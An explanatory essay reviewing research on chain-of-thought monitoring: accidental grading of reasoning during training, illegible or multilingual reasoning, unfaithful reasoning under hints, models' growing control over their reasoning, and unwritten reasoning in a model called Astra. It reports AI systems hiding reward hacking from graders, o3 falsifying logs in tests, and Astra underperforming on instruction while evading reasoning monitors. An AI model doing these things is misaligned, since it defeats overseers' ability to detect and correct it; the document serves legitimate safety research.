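Penalising bad content in a model's chain of thought can train the model to leave that content out while still behaving badly. Suppose a model writes that it will make a program recognise the test cases instead of solving the problem, and a grader reading this reasoning marks it down. An attempt that solves the problem properly will now score higher, but so will one that cheats in the same way without mentioning it. Training strengthens whichever kind of attempt occurs more often. Xiong and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which training directly against a monitor made reasoning harder to monitor.

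Many developers therefore try to keep graders from seeing the reasoning, but they have not always succeeded. OpenAI built a system to detect such failures and found that graders could see the chains of thought in some of the training of its recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of the attempts. OpenAI concluded that substantial damage was unlikely. It asked outside researchers to comment on a draft of its investigation, and one of them, at Redwood Research, published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

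OpenAI's main evidence was that letting the grader see the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to its scores, and that the models' results on a test of monitorability stayed about the same during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got a similar result, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The reviewer mostly agreed, and thought this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the accident had caused. But a rare effect could have gone undetected. Suppose that in one affected attempt in a thousand the model wrote that it wanted power, and that the grader lowered the score only then. This would involve 15 attempts in every million, too few to change the grader's average noticeably. The model could still learn not to mention such goals, while its other reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer put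 the chance that training had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3 percent.

Even small effects are hard to dismiss because there was so much training. Redwood Research guessed that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed 1 percent of the affected grader's scores, which OpenAI's measurements could not exclude, up to 1.5 billion tokens would be affected. In OpenAI's experiments, training on larger numbers of graded samples did not change various features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. The reviewer found this persuasive for the features OpenAI had tested, but noted that a rare admission might disappear more easily than a confident tone.

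Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Exposure does not mean that either company's graders penalised the reasoning, but neither company can treat these models' clean reasoning as evidence entirely unaffected by grading.

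When training DeepSeek's R1, Guo and colleagues judged helpfulness from the final summary alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but they deliberately judged harmlessness from the reasoning and the summary together. This is reasonable when users can read the reasoning, because harmful instructions are just as harmful there. But such training can also remove a harmful thought from the written reasoning without changing how the model reaches its answer.

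### How illegible was R1?

Mixed Chinese and English is still readable to anyone who knows both, but *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reported reasoning that turned into text nobody could follow. Jose gave R1 difficult science questions without the usual multiple-choice options and had another model, GPT-4o, score the reasoning for illegibility. R1 averaged 4.30, and a sizeable minority of its answers scored 7 or higher, including some that were complete gibberish.

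Because R1 is an open model, many companies run copies of it and sell access. All of Jose's requests had gone to one provider, Targon. In 2026 another researcher, who had used R1 often and rarely seen anything like this, repeated the experiment with the same code and questions but a different provider, Novita.

| | Jose's data (Targon) | Rerun (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
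| Scores of 3 or higher | 79.3% | 33% |
| Scores of 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No chain of thought in the rerun scored above 5, and the researcher found none of them meaningfully illegible. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, the rerun was also more accurate, with 48 percent of its answers wrong compared with 78 percent of the original ones. If R1 had developed a private language that helped it think, the original answers should have been at least as good as those in the rerun. The most likely explanation is that Targon was running a damaged or badly configured copy of the model. DeepSeek itself no longer offers R1, so nobody can compare either provider with an official version.

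Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also said that each provider's copy should have been tested for accuracy first, and mentioned feedback that the grader had given some high scores to reasoning that was hard to follow but perfectly legible.

Jose still argued that illegible reasoning might help a model compared with no reasoning, even if clear reasoning would help it more, and that a model able to use text no monitor understands would be worrying. In another experiment in the paper, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, more legible attempts were not generally more accurate. The other researcher replied that the rerun was meant only to show that the gibberish was worse than legible reasoning, and the two agree on that. It remains unclear whether the gibberish was better than no reasoning, but the original scores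 are no longer good evidence that R1's training made its reasoning illegible.

### The vocabulary of o3

The best evidence of strange reasoning now comes from OpenAI's o3, whose chains of thought contain phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In some tests, the word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. A faulty third-party provider can't be the cause, because OpenAI runs the model itself.

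Other words look normal but have changed meaning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied versions of o3 from different points in its training, all before any safety training. As training went on, the model used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly to mean whatever might be grading or supervising it. It also used "Redwood", apparently from the name of the research group, for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing. The researchers had to read many transcripts to notice the shifts in "watchers" and similar words. A monitor that searched for "grader" would have missed these uses.

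People who have studied these transcripts disagree about how to interpret the vocabulary. Some think o3's language drifted because no reward tied its reasoning to ordinary English, much as a person's hurried notes become unreadable to others. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's finding that meanings shifted during training supports this view, at least for o3.

Others think the repeated words are a fault in OpenAI's training that a better method would avoid. They point out that models from many other companies, some more capable than o3, reason in much plainer language. Those companies may have trained their models' reasoning to look tidy, deliberately or by accident, as happened at Anthropic. But if we assume this about every legible model, no observation could count against the theory that reasoning drifts away from plain language by default.

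Safety training seems to have made o3's reasoning harder to read by adding most of the repetitions. Versions of o3 from before that training also use words with shifted meanings, but they have far fewer loops of "disclaim" and "illusions".

Models may also use odd wording because it saves space. Developers often penalise long reasoning because it costs money, and a dense private code would shorten it. The evidence from other models is mostly against this explanation. DeepSeek's V3.2, whose developers penalise both length and language mixing, abbreviates words as its reasoning gets longer. On a puzzle about animals it shortened "dog" to "Dg" and "fish" to "Fs", yet each abbreviation takes two tokens where the full word takes one. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, but would have taken 89 with the words written out in full. In another chain of thought, a Chinese phrase for "don't know"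 contained a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by sound, which a language model doesn't do. Both examples look more like an imitation of people's rough notes than the beginnings of a new language.

For o3, drift best explains the shifted meanings, and the loops look like a defect. Neither explanation is a reason to monitor less closely. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 0.55 percent of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the rate for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context and were more common when the reasoning had begun to repeat itself.

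### Whether the models were hiding anything

Nothing in the studies of language mixing suggests that models switch languages to hide something. If they did, the switches should cluster around things worth hiding, as the Italian does in Bohn's Martial. Instead, the foreign words cluster around technical terms, difficult problems and questions in languages the model knows less well, as we would expect if mixing came from drift or was useful to the model. English and Chinese would also be poor choices for concealment, since they are probably the two languages that monitors read best. However, the studies were not designed to detect concealment. They measured accuracy on mathematics, logic and examination questions, where a model has little to hide.

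In its research on whether models can control their chains of thought, OpenAI similarly describes models' reasoning today as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor" and treats deliberate obscuring as a future danger.

The vocabulary of o3 is harder to judge, because some of it concerned oversight. The model wrote about "watchers" openly, which a model trying to deceive them would not do. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, the model had recorded readings above a permitted limit and could falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Near the end of its training for capability, it misbehaved in 95.2 percent of attempts and reasoned about graders or oversight in 54.9 percent. In the released version, these figures were 0.7 and 2.7 percent. This drop is more difficult to interpret, because the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or just to stop writing such thoughts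 down. OpenAI was still looking for a way to tell the difference.

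## Monitors that must read reasoning in many languages

One AI monitor can read more languages, and far more text, than any historical censor's office could. New Zealand's wartime censors, for example, accepted letters in only five languages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring of all outside use in which Astra, released that September, operates software tools.

But an AI monitor reads some languages much better than others. It may misread a text without anyone noticing, like the judge that praised nonsense in Amharic.

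### Google DeepMind's legibility score

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose two scores for a chain of thought, each from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the text. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning someone would need to reach the same answer. A language model assigns both scores, using long written instructions.

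A chain of thought scores 4 for legibility only if it is easy to follow and entirely in the language of the question. A mixture of languages scores 2, and reasoning wholly in another language scores 0, the same as gibberish. In one example, a model is asked a question in English about the longest side of a right-angled triangle, and its reasoning is correct and complete but in German. That reasoning scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage, while a string of random letters scores 0 for both.

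Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind give two reasons for this rule. They assume that the person who asked the question will be the first to check the model's reasoning, and they consider an unexpected change of language an anomaly that a monitor should flag.

They scored the legibility of the model's reasoning only on difficult questions that it had answered correctly. On an easy question the model may not need its written reasoning, and when it answers incorrectly the reasoning can be confused for reasons unrelated to legibility. To check the scoring, they damaged good chains of thought in several ways, including changing language every few words. Legibility scores then fell to half the maximum or less.

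| Model | Legibility, scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Legibility, scored by Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | Coverage, scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 99.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 93.6 | 95.3 |

No chain of thought scored below 2 for legibility, so none was entirely in the wrong language. Any imperfect chain therefore lost either a quarter or half of the marks. Given R1's average of 99.2 percent, roughly 2 to 3 percent of its chains fell short of full marks, compared with about 5 to 11 percent of Qwen3's. The scoring model mostly flagged repetitive or convoluted reasoning. It detected foreign languages only in R1, which occasionally switched to Chinese.

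These figures are reassuring, but they cover an easy case. The questions came from well-known science, mathematics and abstract-puzzle tests, which are almost entirely in English, so the scores mainly show that models reason in English when questioned in English.

The scoring model was also made by Google, as were two of the models it scored, and a model may rate prose like its own as easier to follow. Emmons and colleagues checked for this bias by repeating the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and concluded that the results were similar. However, the scores of the two Chinese models fell by 1.4 and 3.7 points, while the others hardly changed. Flash is also a Google model, so a scoring model from a different company would have been a better check.

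### Whom the same-language rule misjudges

The rule catches a real failure, because someone who reads only English can't check an answer backed by a page of Chinese. It is also easy to apply, because software can detect a change of language. Developers would want to know if a model that had always reasoned in the user's language stopped doing so after a new round of training.

But suppose that half of a model's users write in Hindi and half in English, and that the model reasons in clear English for all of them. Its average legibility is 50 percent. A model that wrote gibberish for half its users would also average 50 percent, although the developer's English-speaking safety staff could read all of the first model's reasoning and only half of the second's. Coverage distinguishes the two models, because the English reasoning can still get full marks for it and the gibberish gets none. A developer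 therefore needs separate legibility and coverage scores for each language.

Emmons and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that the rule may fail on translation tasks, which can require another language, and for models that reason mainly in one language. A later version might accept any language with plenty of text online.

The rule can also be too generous. Reasoning in Yoruba about a question in Yoruba can earn a 4 even if nobody at the developer reads Yoruba. The score then depends entirely on how well the scoring model reads it.

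Whether the rule makes sense depends on who sees the reasoning first. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company hid the chain of thought when it released its first reasoning model, mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look presentable. If users see only a summary, the first person to read the original is probably an employee, so the languages that employee knows matter most.

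Emmons and colleagues advise developers not to train models on the two scores, because a model could learn to get high scores from the scoring model without becoming easier to monitor. DeepSeek trained R1 with a language-consistency reward, which is close to the language part of the legibility score.

### Models told to reason in Bengali or Yoruba

Asking a model to reason in the user's language doesn't reliably work. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave eight open models general-knowledge questions in 15 languages and told them to think in the language of each question. When the questions were in Bengali, the models wrote only 0 to 20 percent of their reasoning sentences in Bengali. The figure for Yoruba was 5 to 20 percent. The models usually reasoned in English instead. Two of them, both from the Qwen3 family,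 failed even in German, which has plenty of text online, and wrote only about 1 percent of their sentences in it.

The researchers then wrote the first sentence of the reasoning themselves, in the language they wanted, and had the model continue from there. This worked much better, but it often reduced accuracy. The table shows results for four of the larger models.

| Model | Reasoning in Bengali, told → forced (%) | Correct in Bengali, told → forced (%) | Correct in Yoruba, told → forced (%) |
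|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-14B | 2 → 94 | 56 → 34 | 31 → 23 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 17 → 91 | 54 → 49 | 28 → 25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 → 85 | 51 → 65 | 33 → 31 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 1 → 91 | 51 → 62 | 40 → 36 |

Forcing the models to reason in Yoruba lowered accuracy for all eight, and forcing them to reason in Bengali lowered it for six. Each question had four answer options, so guessing would get 25 percent right. One small model scored only 8 percent when forced to reason in Yoruba, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. The two models that improved in Bengali are among the largest, so perhaps the loss of accuracy shrinks as models get better at a language, though two cases are weak evidence.

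Zhao and colleagues tested whether the reasoning itself was worse in some languages by swapping reasoning between languages. They took school mathematics problems that R1-Qwen-14B had already worked through in several languages, gave the model each problem in one language with its own reasoning from another, and had it state only the answer. The model got 38 percent of the Telugu problems right with its Telugu reasoning and 87 percent with its Chinese reasoning. It got 87 percent of the Chinese problems right with its Chinese reasoning and 40 percent with its Telugu reasoning.

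Translating the Telugu reasoning into English first made little difference, and the model then got 37 percent of the Chinese problems right. The weakness was therefore in the reasoning and not just in the model's ability to read Telugu. Translation seems to have lost little that mattered to the answer, which is mildly encouraging for monitors that translate reasoning before reading it.

Another of their experiments suggests that a monitor can learn more from reasoning in other languages than from reasoning in English. The researchers changed a number in the last sentence of a chain of thought and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. R1-Qwen-32B copied the wrong number in 12 percent of English cases, compared with 40 to 61 percent in the ten other languages. In English it evidently had other ways of reaching the answer. But a smaller model copied the error about as often in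 English as in the other languages, and the Qwen3 models rarely copied it in any language, possibly because they had seen the problems in training.

A developer who wants accurate answers for Bengali speakers will usually do better to let the model reason in English, because the model learned mostly from English. An unintended result is that the developer can read reasoning that some of the users can't. Those users get either less accurate answers or reasoning they can't check.

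### Hints in thirteen languages

A monitor that understands every word may still be misled if the reasoning leaves out what determined the answer. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 models in 13 languages in *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages*. They gave the models difficult multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. A simple hint named the answer, while a complex one gave a small formula that the model had to work out. When models chose the hinted answer, the researchers judged that their reasoning failed to honestly show the hint's influence in 95.9 percent of cases on average.

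This percentage covers only the answers that matched the hint. A model that follows the hint on 5 of 100 questions and hides this every time has a rate of 100 percent, even though the hint affected only 5 percent of its answers.

The headline figure shows very little about the effect of language. Onyame and colleagues report the strongest failures in languages with little text online, but also that most combinations of model and language were close to the maximum. If English is near the maximum too, the study has found a general weakness of monitoring and has little room to show that other languages make it worse. The average alone cannot show whether English is that high, because if all thirteen languages counted equally and twelve were at 100 percent, the thirteenth could be as low as 47. But the four example transcripts the researchers published are all in English, and they judged the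 reasoning unfaithful in every one.

Two of those transcripts show that the word "unfaithful" covers different kinds of behavior. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 works out the right answer and then turns to the hint, whose formula contains two letters with no stated values. It tries four ways of assigning values, keeps the two that produce the hinted answer, and submits that answer. The justification is bad, but anyone reading it can see that the hint was responsible. In the other, GPT-OSS-120B works out the right answer and dismisses the hint as nonsense, but gives the hinted answer anyway. A monitor reading only the reasoning could not have predicted that. About two thirds of the failures involved invented procedures, like Haiku's, so the 95.9 percent probably overstates how often a monitor would have missed the hint's influence.

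Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a more encouraging result across 11 models from six families. They were checking earlier work by Google DeepMind that had tested only Gemini models. They also used simple and complex hints, and compared each model with its own answers when it got no hint. Models followed simple hints without admitting it 3 to 38 percentage points more often than this baseline would explain, depending on the model. With complex hints, the largest excess was 5 points. When models used a complex hint, they wrote out the calculation, which Dhoot and Hao counted as open use.

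The baseline matters because a model can choose the hinted answer by mistake. Its reasoning will then correctly omit the hint, which played no part. Dhoot and Hao reduced this problem by using only questions that a model could usually answer correctly without a hint. This roughly halved the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to follow complex hints. A study without such a filter will count some ordinary mistakes as concealment, especially in languages where models make more mistakes, and that alone could make monitoring look worse in Yoruba than in English.

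Onyame and colleagues' own results contain a sign of this. In languages with little text online, complex hints pushed more answers towards wrong options that the hint had not named, which looks like confusion. The researchers also measured the probability GPT-OSS-120B assigned to each answer as it wrote, and found that the model often favoured the hinted answer within the first 15 percent of its response. This is better evidence that the written reasoning came after the decision, at least for simple hints.

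Neither study isolates the effect of language. Dhoot and Hao did not vary the language, and they note that their encouraging results depend on the reasoning staying readable. A clearer test would ask the same questions in each language, use only those the model can answer in that language, and subtract the answers it gives without a hint.

### Whether models can control their reasoning

If a model could choose the language of its reasoning, it could choose one that its monitor reads badly. The models Zhao and colleagues tested mostly could not do this, even when told to. OpenAI has studied *controllability*, its term for a model's more general ability to control features of its chain of thought in ways that would make monitoring harder.

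OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, measured how well models can control their reasoning, using more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary test question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lower case. The 13 models tested followed these instructions between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. They often kept breaking an instruction after writing in their reasoning that they were breaking it. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it made it follow the instructions only slightly more often.

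Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, and models had less when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning also reduced control, and one small model's score fell by more than a factor of ten while it was being trained on mathematics. OpenAI cautioned that following an instruction is only an indirect test of whether a model with bad aims of its own could shape its reasoning to hide them.

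Six months later, in chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found a large increase, from 48 percent for Sol to 93 percent for Astra. The institute found that Astra's control over its reasoning still weakened considerably as the reasoning got longer.

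OpenAI does not know why this happened. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the March study had found. The company is "fairly confident" that graders did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and it does not think changes to the model's design explain the rise. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a commentary on the system card, argues that the model's greater general ability cannot fully explain the rise either, because it is larger than the earlier trend would predict and contradicts the March result.

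Later research from OpenAI makes the March result look less general. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase controllability. The small mathematics model may have been a poor guide to a much larger one with broader training.

None of this shows that Astra chooses languages to avoid its monitors. But models' difficulty in following instructions about their reasoning gave some protection, and developers can no longer rely on it as they could in March.

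### Reasoning that is never written

The greater worry about Astra is reasoning that does not appear in any language. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares a model's written reasoning to a scratchpad. A model that can work out more before writing each word needs the scratchpad less, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

The UK AI Security Institute measured this ability by making models answer mathematics problems immediately. A model's score is the time people need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Astra scored 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. Even so, OpenAI reported that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could, and Dhoot and Hao found a similar difference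 on a smaller scale. Most of the 11 models they tested had to write out their working to multiply two large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not.

OpenAI also measured how well a monitor could work out what Astra had done. It used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and the same kind of score as Xiong and colleagues. When the monitor could read only the reasoning, it scored lower for Astra than for Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes little or nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra's reasoning was longer.

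Length did not explain everything. In one set of health questions, information the testers had added changed Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on what looked like independent grounds. The UK institute found Astra's reasoning generally understandable, but it was more compressed than that of earlier models and had more unclear phrases. The institute also had some preliminary evidence that the reasoning became less legible late in long tasks.

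Two days before the release, *The Information* had reported that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, a design in which the model passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing the next word, so it can do more computation between words. In the extreme case, which researchers call "neuralese", a model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, reported both the alarm and OpenAI's commitment to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable.

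Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and could do little in one step, so if he is right, Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. Hashim pointed out that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Some critics objected to even a small move in this direction because other companies might go further.

The evidence does not yet show how much of the change recurrent depth caused. A doubling of depth seems small beside an almost ninefold increase in the time measure, but nobody knows whether the two should rise in proportion. The November study found that some design changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. A better base model, meaning one that predicts ordinary text more accurately, also improves it. Every developer wants better base models, so avoiding recurrent depth would not stop the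 trend. OpenAI concluded that its models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, although it called both of its measures imperfect.

A few days after Astra's release, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Besides citing unwritten reasoning and models' growing control over what they write, Pachocki said that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

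Better translation does not help with any of this, because there is no text to translate, but monitors can still look at what a model does. In the system card's tests, a monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage in secret, a specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning when a task required writing it down. When OpenAI gave Astra a secret mathematics problem that needed written working, the monitor always noticed. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that this is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the written reasoning that a harmful task requires may all look harmless.

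A model's actions reveal least when it underperforms on purpose. If it deliberately fails a test of dangerous abilities, it gives the same wrong answers as a model that lacks them, and usually only its reasoning could show the difference. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and avoid detection. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor reading the reasoning caught less than 11 percent of Astra's deliberate errors, but almost all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra did this unprompted, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". It is now investigating monitors that directly read the numbers inside the model.
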